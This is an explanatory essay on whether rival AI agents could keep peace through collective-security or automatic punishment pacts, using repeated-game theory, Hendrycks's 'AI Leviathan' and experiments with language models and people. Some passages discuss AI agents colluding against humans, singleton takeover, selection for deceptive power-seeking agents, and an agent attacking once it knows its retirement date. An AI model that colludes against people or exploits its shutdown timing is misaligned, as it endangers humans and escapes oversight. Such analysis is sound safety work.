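# Collective security and automatic punishment pacts among powerful AI agents

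## What a punishment pact among AI agents would be

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members of a group promise to act against any member that attacks another. The idea comes from relations between states, and the best-known attempt at it was the League of Nations, set up in 1920 by the victors of the First World War. A punishment pact is a more exact version of this promise. It specifies a forbidden act, called the breach, and the harm that the other members will do to whoever commits it. The punishment can also be automatic, meaning that a rule or device carries it out once a set condition is met, without any member making a new decision. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It is an open question whether powerful AI agents could keep the peace among themselves through such a pact, with no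 government over them.

Suppose five AI agents, A to E, have comparable power. Different companies or governments built them, and they want different things. Each can seriously harm the others, for example by breaking into their computers, cutting their electricity or emptying their accounts. No higher authority can make all five stop. As of late 2026, no group of AI agents is in quite this position, because people still own the machines and courts still bind the owners. But parts of this situation already exist. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents, while still rare, were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

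Such agents need not be enemies. Hammond and colleagues describe nearly all real dealings as mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed, so all can gain by cooperating but each has some temptation to cheat. They use "conflict" for any outcome in such a setting where some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. War usually fits that description, since fighting destroys things the parties could have shared. Capable agents may still fight, and Hammond and colleagues cite two widely accepted causes: uncertainty about what the other side will do, and the inability to make a peace agreement credible, since each side knows the other could later break it.

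Making agents more obedient would not rule out conflict, because agents that faithfully serve owners with diverging interests can still fight each other. No one can count on redesigning all the agents to want the same things, either, when private, self-interested parties develop them separately. A punishment pact requires less because it changes the consequences an agent faces for attacking without changing any agent's goals.

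### One attack under five arrangements

Suppose that A attacks B. What C, D and E do next depends on the arrangement they live under.

Under collective security, all three act against A. They would also act against B if B had attacked first, because the promise names no enemy in advance. The National Interest's *The Illusions of Collective Security* gives the conventional definition, in which a clearly delineated group agrees that if one member encroaches on another, the rest will act together against it. The article criticizes many people since Woodrow Wilson, the American president who championed the League, for stretching the term until it overlaps with older arrangements. The *Foreign Policy* column *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (2025) separates a strict sense, in which the major powers renounce force and unite against any of them that uses it, from a loose one that includes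 arms-control treaties and ordinary alliances. The column concludes that collective security in the strict sense is not dead because "it was never alive". A punishment pact among AI agents would be collective security in the strict sense, which is harder to build.

An alliance is a promise among some parties to defend one another, usually against outsiders. If A attacks B, B's ally C fights for B, but D and E have no obligation to help. If D is A's ally, it may join the attack, splitting the five into camps. An alliance also leaves open what happens when one ally attacks another, a case collective security is meant to cover.

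A balance of power requires no promises. Each party looks after its own position and opposes whoever threatens to dominate. If A attacks B, then C, D and E each judge whether A would be a danger to them after taking over B. They may well resist A. But they may also stand aside because B is small or because a long fight would weaken two rivals at once, and one of them might even help A in return for a share of the spoils. The same three agents could therefore end up fighting A, as they would under collective security, but neither A nor B could have known this beforehand, which makes the prospect of resistance much less effective at deterring the attack.

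In two-sided deterrence, neither A nor B wants to attack first because the other could still do serious damage in return. C, D and E play no part. This protects only agents that can strike back, whereas a pact would give some protection to a member that an attack has already crippled.

C, D and E can also stay out of it if there is a central enforcer, a separate body with more force than any of them, which stops A itself. The forum post *freeing thucydides* argues that AI could supply one. It says rival powers would gain from a deal to give up their weapons, but have never had a body that could catch and punish cheating and be trusted with their secrets. Within a country, the state does this job. AIs might do it between rivals, for instance by jointly training a successor system or by keeping its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in joint custody. The post, which its author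 labels speculative, expects this process to end in a singleton, one power that holds all military force and keeps it indefinitely. The other likely route to a singleton is for one actor to outgrow the rest. If a singleton is coming, a world of five rough equals is temporary, and a pact among them would have to hold only until one of them wins or all of them merge their forces. A reader's reply beneath the post warns that, as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable and bring on the war before anyone signs a deal.

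In a punishment pact, a group punishes a single attacker. Some scholars of law call punishment by a group "collective punishment", as in the title of Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's 2013 article on law without a state, which includes the phrase "decentralized collective punishment". In the law of war, the same term means penalising a whole group for what some of its members did, which the Geneva Conventions forbid. Punishing only the attacker is harder when the attacker is software. Hammond and colleagues point out that people can easily duplicate AI systems, so "agent A" may be many thousands of running copies, and punishing A could harm copies that had no part in the attack, or people who depend on A's services.

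### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes a version of this idea, the "AI Leviathan", as one of its remedies for selfish AI agents. The Leviathan is a group of cooperating AIs that band together to prevent defectors from exploiting them. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape a war of all against all by handing their power to a common sovereign. The paper is mostly pessimistic, and argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive, gather power and keep to weak moral limits. Training one agent well does not solve this, because other agents may block its goals or draw it into outcomes that none of them wanted.

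The model for a punishment pact among AI agents comes from human foragers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain why nomadic foragers with little stored food were highly egalitarian, when apes and most settled farming societies show a good deal of despotism. The university teaching notes *BOEHM* describe this pattern as a U-shaped curve. Boehm argued that foragers still wanted to dominate others but feared being dominated more, so they jointly committed to putting down any upstart. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the many weak rule the few strong. Weapons helped, since a small person with a weapon can defeat a large one.

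Hendrycks applies this idea to AIs. Agents with different goals would delegate their power to a collective in exchange for protection and order, and the collective would stop any one of them from seizing too much control. Humans would help form the collective and would belong to it. Hendrycks argues that incentives and regulations might prevent a malicious AI from appearing, but that the Leviathan is the best protection against one that already exists. He therefore wants the technical means for AIs to cooperate openly to be in place early. He cites the internet as a warning, because its designers did not have security in mind and decades of patches have not made up for it.

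Hendrycks's Leviathan differs from a punishment pact in two ways. First, it acts against an agent that is gathering power, whether or not that agent has attacked anyone, just as Boehm's foragers acted against upstarts. A pact whose breach is "an attack on another member" has a narrower trigger and leaves an agent free to gain power. The second difference depends on what "delegate" means. Agents that keep their own force and use it together form a pact, while agents that hand it over permanently create a central enforcer. Hendrycks's description allows either. The AI-safety explainer *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* considers the central enforcer and notes that an AI Leviathan might end up with uncontested power, making it in effect a singleton.

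Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and calls it "useless" past that point. Smaller imbalances of power also make the coalition less effective, and power and wealth are often distributed unevenly. The paper's example is eight billionaires who own as much as the poorer half of humanity. Weapons reduced differences in power between people, but there may be no good equivalent against an AI with few vulnerabilities.

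Agents that have learned to act together against a defector could also collude against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with no loyalty to one another could still find such an alliance worthwhile. As a safeguard, Hendrycks proposes keeping the AIs dependent on people, much as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other, but concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AIs and that competition would erode this artificial dependence.

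The last drawback of a Leviathan is that it replaces the risk from one dominant agent with the risk that the whole arrangement breaks down. Hendrycks calls it only "plausible" that several AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI. He argues by analogy, in a paper for a wide audience, and offers no formal model or test of the Leviathan. The analogy is also based on creatures of similar strength who lived in small bands and could watch one another closely. It makes the idea worth examining but doesn't establish whether it would work.

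### The argument in five premises

Critics have long complained that collective security works only where nobody wants to attack, and therefore where nobody needs it. The argument for a pact among AI agents can avoid this complaint by assuming that any member would attack if it would benefit from doing so. The argument then needs five premises.

1. Incentive: the loss that a member expects from punishment outweighs what it expects to gain by attacking. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) shows the logic in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both do worse if both betray. Two prisoners serve one year each if they cooperate and two years each if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer goes free. Add a sanction of more than one year for betrayal, and going free is no longer the better deal, whether the player is a human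 or an AI. If the premise is false, attack pays even when punishment is certain. The pact then only sets a price, and sooner or later some member will pay it. The likeliest case is an agent that expects victory to put it out of everyone's reach.

2. Execution: the members do punish when the time comes. Punishing is costly and dangerous, and by then B may be past saving. As the *Foreign Policy* column observes of states, some will be tempted to stand aside and let others deal with the aggressor. If the premise is false, the threat is a bluff, and an agent clever enough to see through it will attack. This is where most critics locate the failure of the League of Nations.

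3. Accuracy: the members notice breaches, pin them on the right party and do not see breaches where none took place. If they overlook attacks, agents will attack in secret. If they can be wrong about the culprit, D can strike B and leave A to take the punishment. And if they punish an attack that never happened, the pact starts the very war it was meant to prevent, because an innocent target has every reason to treat the punishment as an attack.

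4. Capacity: the rest, acting together, can defeat any one member. If they cannot, nothing but its own preferences restrains the strongest agent, and the pact binds only the weak. Even a true premise covers just the lone attacker. Among five equals, one attacker faces four opponents, but two attackers who have agreed beforehand face only three.

5. Scope: the peace covers those whose safety is at stake. Everything else in the argument could be sound and this premise still fail. A to E might live in perfect peace with one another while people, who are not members, have no protection from any of them.

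One inequality combines incentive, execution and accuracy. Let G be the gain from an attack, L the loss that punishment inflicts, p the chance that an attacker is punished, and q the chance that a peaceful member is punished by mistake. An attack brings G − pL on average and keeping the peace brings −qL, so keeping the peace is better when (p − q)L is greater than G. Suppose the gain is 10 and the loss is 30. If the members catch an attacker 80% of the time and carry out the punishment in half of those cases, p is 0.4. With no mistaken punishments, the expected loss from attacking is 12, so the pact narrowly holds. If the members also mistakenly punish a peaceful member 10% of the time, (p − q)L falls to 9 and attacking becomes the better choice, because staying peaceful gives less protection from the same punishment.

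The premises also conflict with one another. A harsher punishment strengthens the incentive to comply but makes each mistake worse. Making the punishment automatic keeps agents from hesitating to carry it out, but it also removes the delay in which somebody might have noticed an error.

The premises must also keep holding after the members sign, because a pact that works by threat does not remove the wish to attack. Hendrycks, again drawing on Boehm, argues that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without breeding it out, because would-be predators behave well while punishment is likely and keep their "poison sacs" intact. Members of a pact could likewise wait until the others are weak, distracted or unable to detect an attack. An agent that had relied on the pact, and had gone without allies or defences of its own, would then be worse off than if there had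 been no pact.

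## Grim trigger and milder punishment rules

An attacker gains immediately but is punished later, so whether the incentive premise holds depends on how much the agent cares about the future. An agent that expects its owner to switch it off next week has little reason to fear a punishment that would take a year to harm it. Game theorists study this trade-off with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players face the same choice every round and remember what the others did.

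### The grim-trigger condition

In each round, a player either cooperates (leaves the other alone) or defects (attacks). Each player gets R (for "reward") if both cooperate and P (for "punishment") if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and its victim gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the common values T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a lone attacker gets 1 more per round than it would in peace, and each side in a war gets 1 less.

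The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It combines impatience with the chance that the next round never comes. An agent that values next year's income at 95% of this year's, and has a 90% chance of being around to collect it, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An income of R in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ).

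Grim trigger is the rule of cooperating until the first breach and punishing for ever after. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can use threats of this kind to sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* derive how patient they must be. Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A keeps the peace, it earns R/(1 − δ). If A attacks, it earns T once. B then defects for ever, A can do no better than defect as well, and A earns P in every later round. Peace is at least as good for A when

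R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. A larger prize raises the threshold, and a more damaging war lowers it. S does not appear because A is never the victim in this calculation.

In the two-player game, B loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because defecting is B's best reply once A is going to defect for ever. C, D and E have no such reason to join in when A attacks B, so they would need some other incentive to accept the losses from punishing A. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, show that if maintaining a punishment routine lowers a player's payoff at all, two grim-trigger players are no longer in equilibrium, since either could do better by deleting the unused routine.

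### Five agents

Suppose each of the five agents earns 2 a round during peace. An attacker earns 6 in the round when it attacks, and each member that punishes it cuts its income by 0.5 in every later round. If k members punish, the attacker earns 2 − 0.5k in each later round, which replaces P in the condition. With T = 6 and R = 2, attacking brings no net gain when δ ≥ 4/(4 + 0.5k).

| Members that punish | Attacker's later income per round | Lowest δ that deters | Average length of the game at that δ, if δ is only the chance of another round |
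|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.7 rounds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 9 rounds |

The payoffs are made up, but under other payoffs too, the fewer members punish, the more patient an agent has to be for the pact to restrain it. The agent with a δ of 0.86 would attack if it expected one punisher but not if it expected two. The four possible punishers are all the other members, including the victim, so an attack that cripples B leaves at most three.

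Unreliable punishers have the same effect as missing ones. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Participants who could chat with their partner almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time when their partner defected. If pact members were equally unreliable, four punishers would be worth two on average, and the required δ would rise from 0.67 to 0.80.

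### The folk theorem and its limit

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. A player's security level is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it defends itself as well as it can. For any achievable set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its security level, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium that yields those payoffs, provided the players are patient enough. With three or more players, the theorem also requires, roughly, that the group can reward one member without rewarding all of them equally, so that it can compensate those who punish.

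Peace among the five agents meets this description, and this is the main theoretical support for the incentive premise. But many other arrangements meet it too. Suppose that members can pay one another, and that any four can hold the fifth to an income of 0. Then A could collect a tribute of 1 a round from each of the others, leaving them with 1 each and itself with 6. A member that refused to pay would be punished by all the rest, including the other payers, who would be punished in turn if they didn't join in. For patient enough agents, this arrangement can be as stable as an equal peace. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, describes the trouble with the theorem as "explaining too much".

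Permanent war is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are. If the other side will attack in every round regardless, a player that stops fighting makes itself worse off. So the theorem is no reason to expect peace rather than war, and which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the others to do.

Anwar and Georgalos's experiment shows how much expectations can matter. With their payoffs (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17), cooperation requires a δ of only 0.35, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, well above that threshold. Without a chat beforehand, people playing against GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and an estimated 40% of them followed a strategy of always defecting. One chat with the model before the first round raised cooperation to 84%, and constant defection almost disappeared. The payoffs and δ were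 the same in both conditions, and GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, so the difference came from how the people played.

Language models playing one another also fall short of what the theorem allows. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. On a scale from 0% (the payoff from universal defection) to 100% (the payoff from full cooperation), the models averaged 7% in one-off games and 59% when the same players met repeatedly with an 80% chance of another round. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in the repeated games.

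It is less clear whether the models were responding to δ. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the chance of another round between 70%, 80% and 90% made little difference. Grim trigger predicts the same, because all three values are above the 50% threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the models were calculating or cooperating out of habit. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments with much lower values of δ. When the chance of another round fell to 25%, Google's Gemini turned to unconditional defection, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI's model had become more forgiving as that chance fell from 90% to 75%. The designers of a pact based on δ could misjudge an agent like OpenAI's, though in this case they would underestimate how forgiving it is, which is the safer error.

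A patient agent also needs memory, because it cannot punish others unless its behaviour can depend on past rounds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes from the folk theorem that an agent's architecture and discount factor shape the outcome of a repeated game at least as much as its learning rule.

### Punishments that end

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, is milder. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move, so punishment ends one round after the other player returns to cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. But if A defects once, B defects in the next round, A copies that in the round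 after, and the two keep taking turns defecting. If δ is above 1/2, B would do better to let the first defection pass and keep cooperating, so B would rather not carry out the threat. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that both players would willingly follow tit-for-tat after every possible history only if δ is exactly 1/2.

Another option is to punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to peace. In the 3, 2, 1 game, a single round of punishment never deters an attack, because the attacker gains 1 now and loses only 1 later, which it values less. Two rounds deter when δ is at least 0.618, and three when it is at least 0.544, close to grim trigger's 0.5. In the five-agent example, where an attack gains 4 over peace and four punishers together take away 2 a round, three rounds of punishment require a δ of 0.81 and five rounds require 0.71. Ten rounds require 0.67, the same threshold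 to two decimal places as permanent punishment. An agent with a δ near that threshold gives little weight to losses more than ten rounds away, so ending the punishment after ten rounds barely weakens deterrence.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) studies the most effective credible punishments and shows that a group of n players never needs more than n + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player. Five agents would need at most six. An offender's punishment is the same whatever it did, and if it resists, the punishment restarts.

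Ray works through an example of Abreu's that can be read as two firms choosing how much to produce. If both restrict output, they earn 10 each, and a firm that cheats on the other earns 15 for one round. In ordinary competition they earn 7 each, and if both flood the market they lose 15 each. The threat of returning to ordinary competition forever prevents cheating when δ is at least 0.625. The threat of a single round of flooding, followed by a full return to cooperation, prevents it when δ is at least 0.6. Both firms go through with the flooding because cooperation resumes only after they do. A firm that refuses can earn at most 0 in that round and then faces the same round again.

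Punishing only the offender works even better in this example. If one firm permanently holds the cheater's earnings at 0 while earning 7 itself, the threshold drops to about 0.53. This is encouraging for a pact that punishes only the attacker, at least where punishing leaves the punishers well off.

Ray notes that none of this improves on grim trigger in the plain prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already holds a player to its security level. Abreu's methods help only if the members can do something worse to an offender than ordinary hostility. Powerful agents probably could, for instance by cutting off all of A's electricity for a week instead of harassing it for years. In the five-agent example, one round that lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 deters at a δ of 0.67, just like a permanent loss of 2 a round. The short punishment also gives A a reason to stop, whereas an agent under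 permanent punishment has nothing more to lose by attacking again.

The theory does not guarantee that a pact will deter two agents that attack together. An equilibrium only has to withstand a player who changes its strategy alone, and in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for three or more players, everyone ignores simultaneous breaches by several players. If A and B each still gained 6 from a joint attack on C and declined to punish each other, the loss of one punisher would raise the required δ from 0.67 to 0.73.

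### Why severity is free until somebody errs

The harshest credible punishment deters most if every member sees every breach and never sees one that didn't happen. Under those conditions, a threat that works is never carried out, so making it more severe does no harm and can only discourage more agents from attacking. Once mistakes are possible, a false alarm can set off a permanent war, which would be very damaging.

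### A known last round

All of these rules depend on there always being a possible next round. Suppose the agents know they will meet exactly ten times. In round 10 no later punishment is possible, so each does best by attacking. Everyone can foresee this, so good behaviour in round 9 won't be rewarded in round 10, and attacking is best in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, runs back to round 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by using a weighted coin after each round to decide whether to play another.

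Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with an announced end. In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then dropped to 0% in round 10. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. Newer models have since replaced these, and the differences among the tested models suggest that nobody should assume how a successor will behave.

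Gemini 3 Pro's record also shows that cooperation need not unravel back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin offer a reason. In a long game between two players, even a small chance that the other player is "crazy", meaning it will punish a breach whether or not doing so benefits it, can restore nearly the full range of equilibria for most of the game. The final rounds remain vulnerable, though, and in a pact one successful attack in the final round may be all an attacker needs.

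AI agents could well know which round is their last. A developer may announce a model's retirement date, and if the agent does not care what happens to its successor, the others can no longer deter it in that last round by threatening its future income. An attack that defeats everyone who might have punished it also creates a last round. Members would have to hide the replacement date from a departing agent or give it a stake in what happens afterwards.

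## Why members would pay to punish

The execution premise fails if C, D and E promise to punish A but prefer not to once A has attacked.

A threat is credible if the party that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. An ordinary equilibrium doesn't guarantee this. Suppose D threatens to fight A if A attacks B, although D would lose far more in the fight than B's safety is worth to it. If A believes the threat, it stays peaceful and D never has to fight. Neither could gain by changing only its own strategy, so they are in equilibrium even though D is bluffing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring that no player could gain this way at any point the game could reach, including those reached only after a breach. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) defines it as an equilibrium in which no single player would want to back out if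 the players ever had to carry out a threat.

### How many will join

Suppose A has attacked, and B, C, D and E must each decide, at the same time, whether to join in punishing it. A stops only if at least three of them join. Each one that joins loses 2, whether or not the punishment works. If peace is restored, each of the four gains 5, including any that stayed out.

| How many of the other three join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
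|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

The outcome where nobody joins is stable, because a member that joined alone would lose 2 and achieve nothing. The outcome where exactly three join is also stable. Each of the three earns 3 and would get 0 by dropping out, since two cannot stop A. The fourth earns 5 and would get only 3 by joining. It is a second-order free rider, a member that keeps the peace but leaves the burden of punishing to others. The outcome where all four join is not stable, because any of them could go from 3 to 5 by leaving.

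The threat can therefore be credible, but only if members expect the right number of others to join. A member's choice affects the result only when exactly two of the other three join, so joining is worth its cost of 2 only if the chance of that is at least 40%. Since three are enough, each member would prefer to be the one who stays out. If they cannot agree on who stays out and each decides at random, then in the best equilibrium each joins about 78% of the time, and A escapes punishment about one time in five. A could also break up a group of three by paying one of them slightly more than 3 to stay out.

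A penalty of more than 2 for staying out solves much of this. If the penalty is 3, a member that leaves the work to the other three ends up with 2 instead of 5, so it does better by joining, which earns 3. All four then join, and A would have to buy off two of them. A member that is sure of the penalty should join even if it expects to be alone, since it loses 2 by joining and 3 by staying out. But if the joiners impose the penalty, there is no penalty when nobody joins, so that outcome remains stable.

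### Who punishes those who fail to punish

Members lose something by imposing the penalty, so they may leave that to others too. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) describes the danger of an infinite regress, in which each level of punishment needs another level to enforce it.

One solution is to treat a failure to punish as a breach like any other. At every level of enforcement, whoever departs from the current plan is then the next to be punished. Abreu's punishment plans work this way, and they make the threats subgame perfect when players are patient. The logic is odd with only two players. A reviewer of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) notes that the usual proof relies on the original offender to punish its victim for being too lenient. In a larger group, other members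 could punish the lenient victim instead.

Such a rule also requires members to know who is failing in their duty, and during a long peace they may have no way to tell. Sigmund and colleagues point out that when everyone cooperates, second-order free riders look the same as punishers. The free riders' share can grow by chance until an attacker meets no resistance. In a pact among AI agents, a software update could remove one agent's willingness to punish, and the others might not find out until somebody attacked.

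A standing punishment fund exposes free riders before anything has gone wrong, because members pay into it in advance, much as a town pays for a police force. Sigmund and colleagues modelled a population whose members copy whichever strategy earns most. In their main simulations, groups of five can run a joint project that earns each member 2 if everyone contributes. Paying into the fund costs each member 0.7, which leaves 1.3, still more than the 1 a player earns by staying out of the project. In the long run, the fund's supporters take over the population if the fund also fines those who don't pay into it. If it doesn't, they make up only one-seventh of the population, and individuals who punish at their own expense do better. The fund is more stable than individual punishment, but its members pay for it even when there is nobody to punish.

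The fund succeeds in this model only when players can opt out of the project. If everyone must take part, free riders take over. This is a problem for a peace pact, because an agent that leaves the pact can still attack and be attacked. The result matters less if the agents set up the fund by agreement instead of discovering it by trial and error. Once all five pay, a member that stops saves 0.7 and incurs fines of 2.8, so stopping leaves it worse off.

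Members can also check that enough others will join before they commit to punishing. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models individuals who first signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and who act only if enough others have signalled. The loss has to be large enough that bluffing would leave them worse off. Punishing together also reduces the losses from punishment. In the paper's main case, four punishers each lose one-sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter as large. Groups of 18 with a threshold of four punishers achieve about two-thirds of the largest possible gains. Punishment survives even though the other members free-ride on it, because a punisher that gave up would sometimes bring its group below the threshold and lose the benefits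 of cooperation.

If each of the four agents pledged to join a punishment when at least two others do, none would have to fear acting alone, but the pledge would not create willing punishers where none exist. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, a population without punishers normally stays that way unless group members are somewhat related and cooperation is valuable enough. The model also assumes that a heavily outnumbered target cannot hurt its punishers. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) challenges this assumption, and a powerful AI agent probably could hurt its punishers.

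People sometimes settle who should punish without discussing it. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found in a laboratory experiment that groups left punishment to their strongest member, who often punished even at a net loss. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give someone else their power to punish. Punishment by separate individuals failed to overcome free riding, but groups sustained cooperation when members who did not punish empowered those who would. Both solutions concentrate force, which moves a pact closer to having a central enforcer and helps little if the strongest member is the attacker.

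### Forgiveness after a breach

Subgame perfection requires only that no member would gain by backing out alone. After an attack, the members can also talk, and they may all prefer to drop the punishment. Suppose A has taken what it wanted from B and offers to stop at once if nobody punishes it. If the four accept, each gets the full 5 from peace instead of 3, and A avoids the punishment. But if A expects them to accept the offer, it can attack, keep what it took and go unpunished.

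Farrell and Maskin studied this problem, called renegotiation, in two-player games. They doubt that players would carry out grim trigger, because permanent war hurts both sides. If the players believe that cooperation is possible, they have little reason to abandon it forever over one act of cheating. They therefore call an equilibrium "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never leads to a course of play that both players like less than another course in the same equilibrium.

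A punishment can pass this test if it hurts the offender but not the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the offender could cooperate for one round while its victim defects. The offender gets 0 and the victim gets 3, and then both return to cooperating and get 2 each. The victim doesn't want to forgive early because it would get 2 instead of 3. The offender accepts the punishment because refusing only starts it again. This deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in nearly all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs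 and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

For a pact, this suggests making the attacker compensate its punishers. If A had to pay at least 2 to each member that joined in the punishment, members would gain nothing by letting A off. But with more than two players, A could offer separate deals to just enough members to prevent punishment. A device that punishes without the members' approval would also prevent forgiveness, if they could not switch it off.

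Compensation may also make punishment look like a way to earn money. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when they paid outsiders to punish, the people punished later contributed less to others. They argue that payment obscures the message that the behaviour was wrong, because the punisher may only want the money. Members of a pact would have similar reason to be suspicious if one of them stood to profit from declaring a breach.

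### How people punish

Experiments show that many people punish even when they have nothing to gain. The usual test is a public goods game, in which each player does better by keeping their money but the group does best if everyone contributes. In one early version, players went through six rounds with punishment and six without. They never met the same person twice, so a player who reformed a free rider would only benefit strangers. Many paid to punish anyway, apparently out of anger, and contributions rose in the rounds with punishment and fell in the rounds without it.

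*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) adapted this design to compare 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Each player would therefore have 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if no one contributed. In the rounds with punishment, a player who had seen the contributions could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

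With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. In 11 cities, contributions were higher than in the rounds without punishment, and in the other five the change was not statistically significant. The cities differed mainly in how often players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. The more of this "antisocial punishment" a city had, the less its players contributed, with a correlation of −0.90. Revenge was a likely motive. Players didn't know who had punished them, but those punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next, perhaps because high contributors were the most likely to have punished them.

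Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside courts and police and is a poor substitute for them. Their findings weaken the case for a pact with no authority above it, although we cannot tell what caused the difference from a correlation across 16 groups of students.

The successful experiments may also overstate the benefits of punishment. According to the review *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, most studies that find an overall benefit prevent the target from retaliating, and a meta-analysis of 18 societies found signs that journals favour positive results. Sigmund and colleagues note that in experiments of six or ten rounds, punishment often cost groups more than they gained from the extra cooperation, leaving them poorer than they would have been without it. Groups do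 better in longer games, because cooperation becomes common and there is less to punish.

The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central government, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, examined a sample of 88 recent raids. A raid typically involved several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not deal with one another daily. Each risked death for benefits the whole community would share. Some men deserted or held back in battle, and the community punished them, sometimes with collective corporal punishment. A warrior who stays behind is in much the same position as a pact member that refuses to join a punishment.

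Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, presented the Turkana with short invented stories and found that they also wanted to punish people who failed to sanction an offender and people who sanctioned irresponsibly. This supports treating a failure to punish as a breach, though the answers show what people approve of, which may differ from what they would do.

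The Turkana system shows that a group without a ruler can make its members accept great risks for a common cause, but the Turkana used it to wage war on other ethnic groups. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports more generally that people also punish to uphold harmful rules. Among the five agents, penalties for refusing to join could hold together a coalition of attackers as well as a pact against attack.

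## Whether states kept their promises to punish together

The Turkana could punish a warrior who stayed home from a raid by beating him. States that promise to punish an attacker together have much less power to make one another take part, so their record is a closer guide to what powerful AI agents might do. That record includes two attempts at collective security, the League of Nations and the United Nations, and about two centuries of alliances.

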